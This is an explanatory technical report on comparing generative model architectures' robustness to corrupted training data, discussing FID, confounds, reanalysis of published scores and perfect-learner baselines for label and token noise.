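# Comparing the robustness of generative models to corrupted data: what confounds the comparison across architectures

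## What does it mean for a generative model to be robust to corrupted data?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, sounds or text resembling a collection of examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network's output has roughly the statistics of the examples. Real collections contain damage, such as blurred photos, sensor noise, typing errors and wrong captions. A model is robust to corrupted data if such damage does little harm to its output. Researchers measure this by damaging data in a controlled way and recording how much worse the output gets. Some also rank whole kinds of generative model by their robustness.

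In these rankings, an "architecture" is the family a model belongs to, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs), diffusion and flow models, or autoregressive models. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the wiring of the neural network. Models from different families can share the same wiring. A Transformer, the wiring behind most chatbots, can write text one piece at a time in an autoregressive model or remove noise from an image in a diffusion model. But two models from different families may also differ in their wiring, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in robustness to the family alone.

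### How the four architectures learn and generate

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a complete image in one pass. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better distinguish real images from generated ones and updating the generator to make its images harder to distinguish from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed to produce images.

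A VAE also has two networks, but both are trained on the same objective. An encoder compresses each training image into a short code (strictly, a bell-shaped distribution over codes), and a decoder turns codes back into images. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a fixed standard distribution. This penalty makes generation possible, because the model produces a new image by drawing a random code from the standard distribution and decoding it. The images tend to be blurry. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reports blurrier samples from a VAE than from the three diffusion and flow models it was compared with.

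Diffusion models work by removing noise. During training the algorithm takes an image x₀, mixes in a random noise pattern ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t sets how much of the image survives at noise level t, and adjusts the network to predict ε from x_t. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little at each step. Flow models do something close to this. In the simplest version the algorithm draws a straight line from a noise sample z to a real image y, and the network learns the velocity y − z at points along the line; generation then follows the learned velocities from noise to image. The noise in both recipes is part of the method and does not count as corruption, since the algorithm knows exactly what it added. Corruption is damage already present in x₀ or y.

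Autoregressive models split an example into a sequence, usually of tokens (words or fragments of words), and learn the probability of each token given all those before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … The models generate output one token at a time, using their own earlier output as the preceding tokens, whereas in training those tokens always come from the real example.

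Some systems also combine model families. According to Chen, latent diffusion runs the noise-removing steps on a compressed code and passes the result to a decoder, so the label "diffusion model" describes only part of such a system.

### Three places where corruption can enter

Corruption most obviously enters through the training examples, in which case robustness means how well a model can still learn from partly corrupted data. Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, replaced up to 30% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with versions damaged by patches of noise, blur, black and white specks or shifted contrast. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, corrupted text instead, replacing some of the tokens their language models were trained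 to predict with random ones.

Corruption can also affect the labels or other conditions attached to the examples. Many image models take an instruction, such as a class name, and learn what it means from labelled images. In a further experiment, Peng and Jin left the CIFAR-10 images intact but gave some of them the wrong class label. With half the labels wrong, a separate classifier recognised the requested class in 41% of the generated images, compared with 94% for a model trained on correct labels. Yet the usual score for image quality stayed fairly stable. Whether the model counts as robust therefore depends on whether one measures image quality or how often the images match the requested class.

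Finally, a trained model can receive a corrupted input. Its parameters no longer change, so robustness here means coping with the damage or repairing it while processing the input. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which plants wrong tokens in program code and scores how well language models find and fix them. A good result on this test is not evidence that the same model would have tolerated wrong tokens throughout its training data, or vice versa.

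The amount of corruption in a test depends on its severity and its rate. Severity is how much each damaged item changes, for instance the strength of the noise. The corruption rate is the share of items, labels or tokens that are damaged. Li and Dong varied the rate. Other experiments damage every image and vary the severity, but a step in severity may not be the same size for different kinds of damage.

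### The clean target and the corrupted target

If every photograph in a training set shows fog, a model that learns perfectly from this set will produce foggy photographs. This is a complete success under the corrupted target, where the goal is to reproduce the distribution the model trained on, but a failure under the clean target, where the goal is to reproduce the distribution of photographs without the corruption.

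*Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich, 2026) reports results for ordinary flow models trained on CIFAR-10, comparing their output with clean images using FID, a distance for which lower is better. The FID was 8.35 after training on clean images and 135.0 after training on images with added random noise. Much of the second score is probably due to the model learning the noisy data well, rather than failing to learn. In flow matching, the network learns velocities along straight lines from random noise to the training images. If those images are noisy, the lines end at noisy images, and a network that learned the velocities exactly would generate the noisy distribution exactly.

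Urbański and colleagues then changed the goal to generating clean images. Near the end of each generated path, their method uses the known properties of the noise to calculate the average clean image that could lie behind the current noisy one, and outputs that instead. On the same noisy data, the FID fell from 135.0 to 17.4. Both models are flow models, and the scores differ because only the second procedure has that goal.

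*SFBD-OMNI* (2025) credits AmbientGAN, from 2018, with showing that a GAN can recover the true distribution from corrupted samples alone. AmbientGAN applies the known damage to the generator's images before the discriminator compares them with the damaged training images. If the two damaged sets match and the damage leaves enough information behind, the generator's undamaged images must match the clean distribution. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) states the same aim formally as sampling from a distribution of interest, p₀, when the data come from a mixture of p₀ and a degraded distribution, q₀. In *Flow Matching under Noisy Latent Structure* (2026), by contrast, the perturbation is part of the distribution the model should learn.

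The right target depends on the application. A microscopist with noisy recordings wants a model of the clean data, while someone simulating the output of a cheap camera wants the noise kept. But a ranking needs to use the same target for all its models, because a GAN with a built-in correction and a plain diffusion model are trained to fit different distributions.

### How FID works

Most comparisons of image models use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017).

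1. Choose a reference set of real images. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set.
2. Pass each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. Ignore the class it outputs and keep the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer, a late stage at which the network has condensed the image into a summary. These numbers are the image's features, and the network is the feature extractor.
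3. Calculate the mean of the features over all reference images, μr, and their covariance, Σr, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together.
4. Generate a large number of images with the model (50,000 in the original procedure) and calculate μg and Σg in the same way.
5. Combine the four quantities:

FD = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the spreads. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ stands for a matrix square root. The expression is zero if the means and covariances agree. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula in this form and note that it also works on features from other networks. The general name is Fréchet distance, and FID is the case with Inception-v3. The formula treats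 each set of features as a multidimensional bell curve. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, lists this approximation first among FID's weaknesses.

With a single feature the matrices shrink to ordinary variances, and the formula becomes one that can be done by hand:

FD = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. Take an invented feature, "brightness". Clean photographs have mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Fog makes everything paler and more alike, so foggy photographs have mean 8 and standard deviation 1. Two models train on the foggy set. Model A reproduces it exactly. Model B learns it less well and ends up with mean 7 and standard deviation 1.5.

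| Invented example | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to clean reference set | Distance to foggy reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 1 | (5 − 8)² + (2 − 1)² = 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 7 | 1.5 | (5 − 7)² + (2 − 1.5)² = 4.25 | (8 − 7)² + (1 − 1.5)² = 1.25 |

Model A scores better against the foggy reference set, and model B scores better against the clean one. We can't tell from the score whether B can actually infer clean images from foggy ones or is a poor learner whose errors happen to bring its outputs closer to the clean set. The 10 in the table is the perfect-learner baseline, the score a model would get if it learned the corrupted training distribution exactly.

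Real images behave the same way. Heusel and colleagues took photographs of faces, damaged them with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and specks, or replaced some of them with pictures of other things, and measured FID against the originals. FID rose with every increase in the damage. Since no generative model produced these images, the distance came from the corruption alone, and a model that copied such a damaged set faithfully would be just as far from the originals.

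Scores also depend on the details of the evaluation procedure. Li and Dong, for example, generated 5,000 images instead of 50,000 and used clean test images as the reference set. Urbański and colleagues warn that their FID values are comparable only within a single table, because protocols differ between tables.

### Confounds, and what a claim about architectures has to show

Suppose a lab trains a GAN on portraits and a diffusion model on street scenes, blurring a fifth of the images in each set. The GAN's FID rises by 5 and the diffusion model's by 15. The datasets could explain this gap, because street scenes have more of the fine detail that blur removes. If the models had been swapped, the GAN might have shown the larger rise, so the result doesn't show that GANs tolerate blur better. The dataset is a confound here, meaning something that differs between the things being compared, along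 with the feature of interest, and that can affect the result by itself.

The training loss, the formula for the error that training reduces, can be a less visible confound. Li and Dong changed only the loss of their diffusion model and kept the network, settings and training budget fixed. As the corruption rate went from 0 to 30%, mean FID against clean images rose by 57.6 points with the standard loss (from 35.4 to 93.0) and by 45.1 points with one that gives less weight to large errors (from 32.4 to 77.5; increases are own calculation from the published means). The 12.5-point gap between these increases may be partly due to chance, since each mean covers only three training runs and the standard deviations at 30% are 29.6 and 19.7. Whether the gap came from the loss or from chance, it did not come from the architecture, which was the same throughout.

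A claim that one architecture is more robust than another is a claim about their robustness drops, meaning how much each one's score worsens when the training data is corrupted. Say a GAN has an FID of 20 when trained on clean data and 24 on corrupted data, while a diffusion model goes from 5 to 15. The diffusion model is better in both conditions, so it is the right choice for anyone who just needs good images. But corruption raised its FID by 10 points and the GAN's by only 4, so the GAN is more robust by this measure. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of corruption depends on the architecture. Its size here is (15 − 5) − (24 − 20) = 6 points. Calculating it takes at least four scores, one for each architecture in each condition, so a table that shows only the corrupted scores is not enough.

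On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, Urbański and colleagues compared their corrected flow model with published results for Ambient Diffusion, a diffusion method that also aims at the clean target. Without noise, the diffusion method did better, with an FID of 2.40 against 4.93. At the highest noise level, the flow model did better, with an FID of 10.09 against 12.97. FID rose by 10.57 points for diffusion and 5.16 for flow (own calculation), so there is an interaction between method and noise level. These results don't establish whether the architecture causes it, because the comparison is confounded by other differences. The two methods correct for noise in different ways, and Urbański and colleagues note that Ambient Diffusion builds on a highly optimised network design while theirs is less mature.

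## Can the same scores put the architectures in different orders?

*Diffusion-C* (Bae, Lee and Lee, 2023) is an early direct comparison of diffusion models and GANs trained on corrupted images. It tests four models from only two architectures. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) is the standard diffusion method, which uses many small denoising steps, and DDIM generates images from such a model faster by skipping most of the steps. DCGAN is a GAN built from convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. WGAN-GP is a GAN with a different loss. Its discriminator can output any number instead of a probability, and the loss penalises it if small changes in an image change its output too steeply.

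The training images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes). Bae and colleagues trained on the clean images and on seven corrupted versions of each dataset. The corruptions were impulse noise (stray black and white pixels), shot noise (random grain), glass blur, motion blur, added brightness, fog and spatter (which imitates a wet picture). They scored the output with FID, but reported DDIM scores for only one of the four datasets.

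| FID | Clean | Fog | Brightness | Impulse | Shot | Glass | Motion | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DDPM | 11.45 | 33.73 | 14.93 | 5.12 | 8.91 | 21.24 | 16.11 | 13.46 |
| MNIST, DCGAN | 61.48 | 61.54 | 68.82 | 251.80 | 64.25 | 72.65 | 105.53 | 101.99 |
| MNIST, WGAN-GP | 96.40 | 140.51 | 95.51 | 133.60 | 95.99 | 86.61 | 108.52 | 150.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DDPM | 17.35 | 42.84 | 16.53 | 14.40 | 15.91 | 33.89 | 25.25 | 18.67 |
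| Fashion-MNIST, DCGAN | 46.14 | 94.69 | 51.69 | 249.99 | 53.02 | 125.92 | 191.63 | 59.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, WGAN-GP | 110.02 | 144.12 | 97.08 | 136.92 | 70.64 | 68.72 | 128.79 | 99.07 |
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 33.53 | 39.23 | 35.91 | 30.38 | 23.56 | 22.39 | 26.27 | 29.02 |
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | 189.13 | 189.93 | 231.99 | 304.68 | 190.53 | 209.24 | 151.07 | 238.97 |
| CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP | 126.25 | 100.62 | 119.96 | 113.48 | 117.75 | 113.98 | 136.57 | 171.68 |
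| CIFAR-100, DDPM | 44.31 | 44.10 | 41.26 | 28.76 | 28.23 | 25.62 | 29.82 | 34.60 |
| CIFAR-100, DDIM | 70.16 | 71.63 | 68.55 | 52.33 | 67.35 | 61.23 | 56.88 | 65.60 |
| CIFAR-100, DCGAN | 190.74 | 257.49 | 211.35 | 228.49 | 164.11 | 190.65 | 195.47 | 244.30 |
| CIFAR-100, WGAN-GP | 134.46 | 94.50 | 123.13 | 120.93 | 153.76 | 132.79 | 98.73 | 152.93 |

Bae and colleagues ranked DDPM first, followed by DDIM, WGAN-GP and DCGAN, and named fog as the corruption that hurts diffusion models most. DDPM has the lowest FID in every column for every dataset, including the one for clean data, so its low scores on corrupted data don't show that corruption harmed it less.

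### Three orders from the MNIST fog scores

Brightness comes before fog in the original DDPM table but after it in the two original GAN tables, so anyone who matches the columns by position will compare the wrong numbers. The table above lists the corruptions in one order. The DDPM fog label can be checked because a separate experiment on fog severity repeats the measurement at the lowest level. It gives 33.70, 42.80, 39.23 and 44.11 for the four datasets, almost exactly the numbers in DDPM's fog column. There is no such check for the GANs, so their labels have to be taken as printed.

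Here are the MNIST scores for fog. The last two columns are own calculations.

| | Clean FID | FID with fog | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 11.45 | 33.73 | 22.28 | 2.95 |
| DCGAN | 61.48 | 61.54 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WGAN-GP | 96.40 | 140.51 | 44.11 | 1.46 |

The same six scores give three different orders, depending on how they are compared. From best to worst, the order is DDPM, DCGAN, WGAN-GP by the final score; DCGAN, DDPM, WGAN-GP by the increase; and DCGAN, WGAN-GP, DDPM by the ratio. If fog and brightness were mistakenly swapped in the GAN tables, correcting the error would put WGAN-GP first and DDPM last by both the increase and the ratio, but DDPM would still have the best final score.

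The order by increase also has one GAN at the top and the other at the bottom, so being GANs doesn't explain why DCGAN was steady here and WGAN-GP was unsteady.

Even the increase depends on the choice of scale. Heusel and colleagues' formula for FID gives a squared distance, so one could also take the square root and compare distances, and neither scale is clearly the right one. On the square-root scale, DDPM goes from 3.38 to 5.81 and WGAN-GP from 9.82 to 11.85 (own calculation). DDPM then has the larger increase, 2.42 against 2.04, and drops from second place to last.

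Other cases show the same pattern as MNIST fog. The table shows how often each model comes first under each summary, across the 28 combinations of dataset and corruption on which all three models have scores (own calculation).

| Summary | DDPM | DCGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest final FID | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest increase | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Smallest ratio | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Swapping the fog and brightness labels for the GANs would change only one of these results, moving a first place by ratio from WGAN-GP to DDPM. So DDPM leads throughout if the question is which model to use on corrupted data, but loses that lead if the question is which model corruption harms least.

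Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If model A is better on clean data and model B is better on corrupted data, B has degraded less on any scale that keeps the order of the scores. The CelebA-HQ results of Urbański and colleagues contain such a crossover, with diffusion ahead on clean data and flow ahead at the highest noise level. The *Diffusion-C* scores contain four, all between the two GANs. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, DCGAN beats WGAN-GP on clean images (46.14 against 110.02) but loses to it with glass blur (125.92 against 68.72). There are no crossovers between DDPM and either GAN, so the firmest differences in robustness in the *Diffusion-C* scores are within one architecture.

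### Why corruption can lower the FID

The corrupted score is better than the clean score in 37 of the 84 comparisons (own calculation, excluding DDIM). For example, DDPM's FID on CIFAR-10 is 33.53 with clean images and 23.56 with shot noise. On CIFAR-100, all seven corruptions lower DDPM's FID.

In the appendix, Bae and colleagues define DDPM's performance as the similarity between its output and the corrupted originals (the corrupted target). DDPM's fall from 33.53 to 23.56 therefore means that it matched the noisy images more closely than it had matched the clean ones, not that noise improved the pictures. They give no separate definition for the GANs, so presumably the same one applies.

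A model can also get a lower FID on corrupted images without matching them any better. FID grows with the square of the features' scale, so if corruption makes images more alike, the same relative error gives a lower score. Suppose the invented brightness feature again has a standard deviation of 2 for clean photographs and 1 for foggy ones, and a model always misses the mean by a tenth of the standard deviation and makes the standard deviation a fifth too small. Its distance is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 on clean images and 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 on foggy ones. The distance is four times smaller for foggy images, even though the model makes the same relative errors on both.

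Something like this may have happened in the severity experiment, which trained DDPM on five levels of fog. On MNIST, the FID fell from 33.70 at level 1 to 17.77 at level 5. Bae and colleagues suggest that fog may have helped DDPM extract features from greyscale images. Another possible explanation is that thick fog leaves less to learn. Bae and colleagues did not publish the spread of the features, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The FID rose only slightly on CIFAR-10 (from 37.60 to 40.12) and CIFAR-100 (from 44.11 to 48.41). Measuring how much more damage each level does is a separate problem of calibration.

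The scores would be very different if the reference set were clean images. *Denoising Score Distillation* (2025) reports FIDs of 73.74, 127.22 and 205.52 for CIFAR-10 training sets with noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A model that learned the noisy data perfectly would get these scores. The paper's method, which aims to recover clean images, scored 21.63 when trained on the noisiest set. If the reference set were noisy instead, an exact copy of the training set would score better than this method.

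*Ambient Diffusion* (2023) compared diffusion with a GAN under the clean target, using CIFAR-10 images with missing pixels. Its diffusion method deletes additional pixels during training and has the network restore them, which teaches the network to fill in pixels that were missing from the start. This model beat AmbientGAN at every corruption level, while an ordinary diffusion model did well at low levels and collapsed at high ones. The advantage at high levels therefore came with the correction for missing pixels, and a result for "diffusion" would depend on which of the two diffusion models was tested.

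### Weak starting points

The clean scores in *Diffusion-C* are far worse than those other researchers obtained with the same kinds of model. The comparison score for DDPM comes from the original paper, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Both GANs are older than FID, so their comparison scores come from later papers by Heusel and colleagues and by Lucic, Kurach and colleagues. For *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tuned each GAN extensively and then trained it 50 times.

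| Clean data | FID in *Diffusion-C* | FID elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 33.53 | 3.17 (original paper) |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 189.13 | 37.7 (Heusel and colleagues) |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 126.25 | 29.3 (Heusel and colleagues), 55.8 (Lucic and colleagues) |
| WGAN-GP, Fashion-MNIST | 110.02 | 24.5 (Lucic and colleagues) |
| WGAN-GP, MNIST | 96.40 | 20.3 (Lucic and colleagues) |

Evaluation procedures explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. The original DDPM scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images, and even the higher score is less than a sixth of 33.53. A score of 3.17 is also no longer a demanding standard, since *Jumping up and down* (2026) lists 1.97 for EDM, a more refined diffusion method, and reports 2.07 for its own model.

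Weak models complicate the comparison because their scores may have little room to get worse. DCGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 was 189.13 without fog and 189.93 with it. If its images barely resembled the training set even without fog, this stability is not evidence of robustness. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) warns that a small change in a poor score does not indicate reliable generation. A weak baseline could also exaggerate a drop, for example if a badly tuned GAN fails on noise that a well-tuned one could handle. Bae and colleagues report that DCGAN suffered mode collapse with impulse and shot noise, producing much the same image repeatedly. Better tuning might have prevented this, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

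*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, deals with this by giving each model two scores. One compares its performance with that of a naive baseline, the other with that of the same model trained without the shift. A useless but stable model does badly on the first score and well on the second. Li and Dong solved this differently in their comparison of losses. Their FIDs are also high because they deliberately used a small diffusion model and short training, but all versions started from similar clean scores. The final score, the increase and the ratio then agree on which of the two losses described earlier did better (own calculation).

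*Diffusion-C* also reports no repeated runs, so an increase of 0.06 could easily be chance. One of its tables appears to contain a copying error. The fog comes from an algorithm that draws fractals (patterns that repeat at different scales), so *Diffusion-C* also trains models on red, green and blue fractal images to test whether fractals in general cause trouble. The eight DDPM scores for the green images are identical to the eight for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 fog score of 39.23 reappears in the severity experiment, so the green row is probably the wrong one. That leaves the red and blue images as evidence for DDPM. Fog raised its FID on them only slightly, from 26.16 to 26.19 and from 21.76 to 24.52.

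### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to compare classifiers, which name the object in a picture, when their accuracy on standard test images differs. In its example, one classifier's accuracy is 80% on standard test images and 75% on new images from a different source, while another's is 90% on the standard images and 76% on the new ones. The second classifier is more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

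A more accurate classifier should do better on new images anyway. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better than its standard accuracy predicts. To get the prediction, they took 78 classifiers with no special robustness training and measured both accuracies for each. They rescaled the accuracies with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. If β(x) is the accuracy on new images that this line predicts for a standard accuracy of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

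ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its standard accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the new images. A model on the line has a value of zero.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still not be useful. On a test with similar video frames, classifiers trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but their accuracy on the difficult frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary versions of the same network. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and they want a good technique to score above zero on both measures.

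The comparison depends on a linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that this relationship explained 99.0% of the variation among 790 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on foggy images, and 94.0% among 519 models tested on images with altered brightness. The relationship was much less regular with Gaussian noise. On tissue slides from a new hospital, classifiers with 95% standard accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy. All these classifiers were trained on undamaged images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break or even reverse the relationship, so it may not hold in experiments that corrupt the training data.

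Researchers have already applied the idea to generative models, though not with FID. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) used generative models to classify images and measured their accuracy. On some datasets they had effective robustness, and on others they fell on the same line as ordinary classifiers. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, replaced accuracy with the loss of language models on different texts. They used over 6,000 saved training states and fitted curves of the form

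L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are a model's losses on two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses it could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, while switching from Llama to Mamba, a language model with quite different wiring, barely moved it. Both models are autoregressive, however, so this doesn't tell us whether a diffusion model would lie on the same curve.

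For FID, where lower is better, the natural version would be the corrupted score that the line predicts minus the actual one. When a straight line is fitted to the MNIST fog scores of only three models, DCGAN scores 23.1 points better than predicted, DDPM 9.5 points worse and WGAN-GP 13.6 points worse (own calculation). The clean scores alone decide most of this ranking. When a least-squares line runs through three points, the middle one always lies on one side and the outer two on the other, and the relative sizes of their distances from the line depend only on the clean scores. With these clean scores, DDPM comes second whatever the corrupted scores are. For impulse noise, the calculation puts WGAN-GP first, although its FID rose from 96.40 to 133.60 while DDPM's fell from 11.45 to 5.12.

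If we instead draw the line through the two GANs, it predicts a foggy FID of −51.6 for DDPM, which is impossible because a squared distance cannot be negative.

CIFAR-100 has a fourth model, DDIM, but this hardly helps. With fog, the fitted line ranks WGAN-GP first, then DDIM, DDPM and DCGAN. Refitting the line without WGAN-GP moves DCGAN ahead of DDPM, though the scores of both are unchanged (own calculation).

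A usable line would need many models of each architecture. Checkpoints saved during training could supply them with little extra training, since Miller and colleagues found that classifiers stay on the same line throughout training. Taori and colleagues caution that the baseline may depend on the architecture, so GANs and diffusion models would each need their own line, and the two could be compared meaningfully only at clean scores that both can reach. There are no such scores in *Diffusion-C*, because even the better GAN has more than twice DDPM's FID on clean data for every dataset.

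## Are language models more robust to corrupted training data than diffusion models?

GANs and diffusion models both produce images, so one score can cover them. Language models and image models have no score in common, but Peng and Jin compared them in work that appeared in December 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with half of its target tokens wrong, its loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. When they trained a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with half of its labels wrong, the share of its images that matched the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6%. They conclude that autoregressive language models are remarkably resilient, while class-conditional diffusion models (those that generate an image for a requested class) degrade catastrophically.

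But even a model that learned the corrupted data perfectly would show most of the change in both cases, so the contrast comes mainly from the scores. Part of each drop is still real.

### How Peng and Jin ran the experiments

Peng and Jin trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens of web pages. They replaced target tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 50,257 and left the preceding tokens intact. The score is the negative log-likelihood on clean text, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.87 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 5.7% (own calculation).

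For the diffusion models, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Peng and Jin drew the wrong labels at random from the other classes. The score is how often the separate classifier recognises the requested class.

They also trained classifiers on both datasets with the same kind of wrong labels and measured their accuracy on clean test images. Classifiers are a useful control, even though they aren't generative models, because the images and the corruption are the same.

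For every 100 correct examples, Peng and Jin added 10, 30, 50 or 100 incorrect ones, which gives corruption rates of 9.1%, 23.1%, 33.3% and 50%. In the main experiments they lengthened training in proportion, so that each model still processed as many correct examples as it would have without corruption.

### Why they expect diffusion models to be fragile

Peng and Jin explain the contrast with two principles. One is the richness of the conditioning information, or how much the input tells the model about the output. GPT-2 predicts one token from up to 1,024 tokens of context, and a classifier predicts one label from a whole image, but a class-conditional diffusion model has to produce a whole image from only a label. They argue that a rich input leaves fewer plausible outputs, which makes the task simpler and wrong targets less harmful.

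The other principle is the absolute information content of the training data, roughly the total amount of correct information in it. The evidence offered for it comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With half the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.8% on a subset with ten classes and from 64.5% to 45.9% on one with a hundred. On the full set of 1.28 million images, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, although the subsets have about as many images per class as the full set.

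Peng and Jin also propose a mechanism based on gradients, the directions in which training examples pull the model's parameters. In an untrained GPT-2, the gradients of clean examples pointed in similar directions (mean cosine similarity 0.52, where 1 means the same direction), while those of corrupted examples had a similarity of about zero. Adding up gradients over many examples therefore strengthens the clean signal, while the corrupted gradients partly cancel. At 50% corruption, increasing the batch size from four examples to eight raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.96 to 3.83. This makes it plausible that large batches help GPT-2. Peng and Jin didn't make the same measurement on a diffusion model, so this result can't explain why the two would differ.

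### What a perfect learner would score

Each score has its own perfect-learner baseline. Suppose a GPT-2 trained on clean text gives the correct token a probability of p. If a fraction e of the targets are random draws from a vocabulary of V tokens, a model that learns the corrupted targets exactly gives that token the probability

q = (1 − e) · p + e/V.

The last term can't be negative, so −ln q is at most −ln p − ln(1 − e). The loss on clean text therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − e) nats, which is 0.693 at e = 0.5. With a starting loss of 2.87, the predicted loss is about 3.56, and Peng and Jin measured 3.59. The true rise for a perfect learner is a little below the limit, because e/V reduces the loss on tokens to which the clean model gave very low probability.

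The loss on the corrupted training text also fits this account. It averaged 7.58 nats for the model with 50% corruption and 2.84 for the clean model. A perfect learner's loss would be about 2.84 + 0.69 = 3.53 nats on each correct target and about ln(2 × 50,257) = 11.52 on each random one, since random draws are unpredictable. The average is 7.52 (own calculation). Peng and Jin describe the high training loss as the result of fitting the noise, and its size is close to what a perfect learner would produce.

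For diffusion, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, show that ordinary training on wrong labels converges to a mixture of classes. Asked for a cat, a perfect learner draws a cat with probability 1 − e and something else with probability e. If A is the agreement of the clean model and C the number of classes, the expected agreement is

(1 − e) · A + e · (1 − A)/(C − 1).

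The second term covers images of the wrong class that the classifier mistakes for the requested one, and it adds at most 0.4 points here. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the prediction is 47.4%.

This baseline also applies to GANs. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) explains that noisy labels are a problem for standard conditional GANs because they fit the joint distribution of images and corrupted labels. In *Latent Space Conditioning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the accuracy of a conditional GAN on MNIST fell almost in proportion to the share of wrong labels.

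Flipped labels affect a classifier's accuracy differently because accuracy depends only on the top guess. If a classifier trained on clean labels gives class y the probability p(y), a perfect learner of the flipped labels gives it (1 − e) · p(y) + e · (1 − p(y))/(C − 1). This increases with p(y) as long as e is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. The most probable class therefore stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

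The next table compares these predictions with Peng and Jin's measurements. All values are percentages, and the columns headed "perfect" are own calculations.

| Corruption rate | CIFAR-10 diffusion, perfect | Measured | CIFAR-100 diffusion, perfect | Measured | CIFAR-10 classifier, perfect | Measured | CIFAR-100 classifier, perfect | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.1 | – | 65.2 | – | 95.3 | – | 79.0 |
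| 9.1% | 85.6 | 84.2 | 59.3 | 54.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| 23.1% | 72.5 | 69.9 | 50.3 | 38.9 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| 33.3% | 62.9 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 30.4 | 95.3 | 89.2 | 79.0 | 63.7 |
| 50% | 47.4 | 40.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 95.3 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 61.7 |

Peng and Jin also ran a series on GPT-2 with the total amount of training held fixed. The last row comes from the main experiments with longer training. The predictions and differences are this report's own calculations, made before rounding.

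| Corruption rate | Perfect learner, at most | Measured loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 2.87 | – |
| 9.1% | 2.96 | 2.98 | 0.02 |
| 23.1% | 3.13 | 3.16 | 0.04 |
| 33.3% | 3.27 | 3.35 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 3.56 | 3.65 | 0.09 |
| 50%, longer training | 3.56 | 3.59 | 0.03 |

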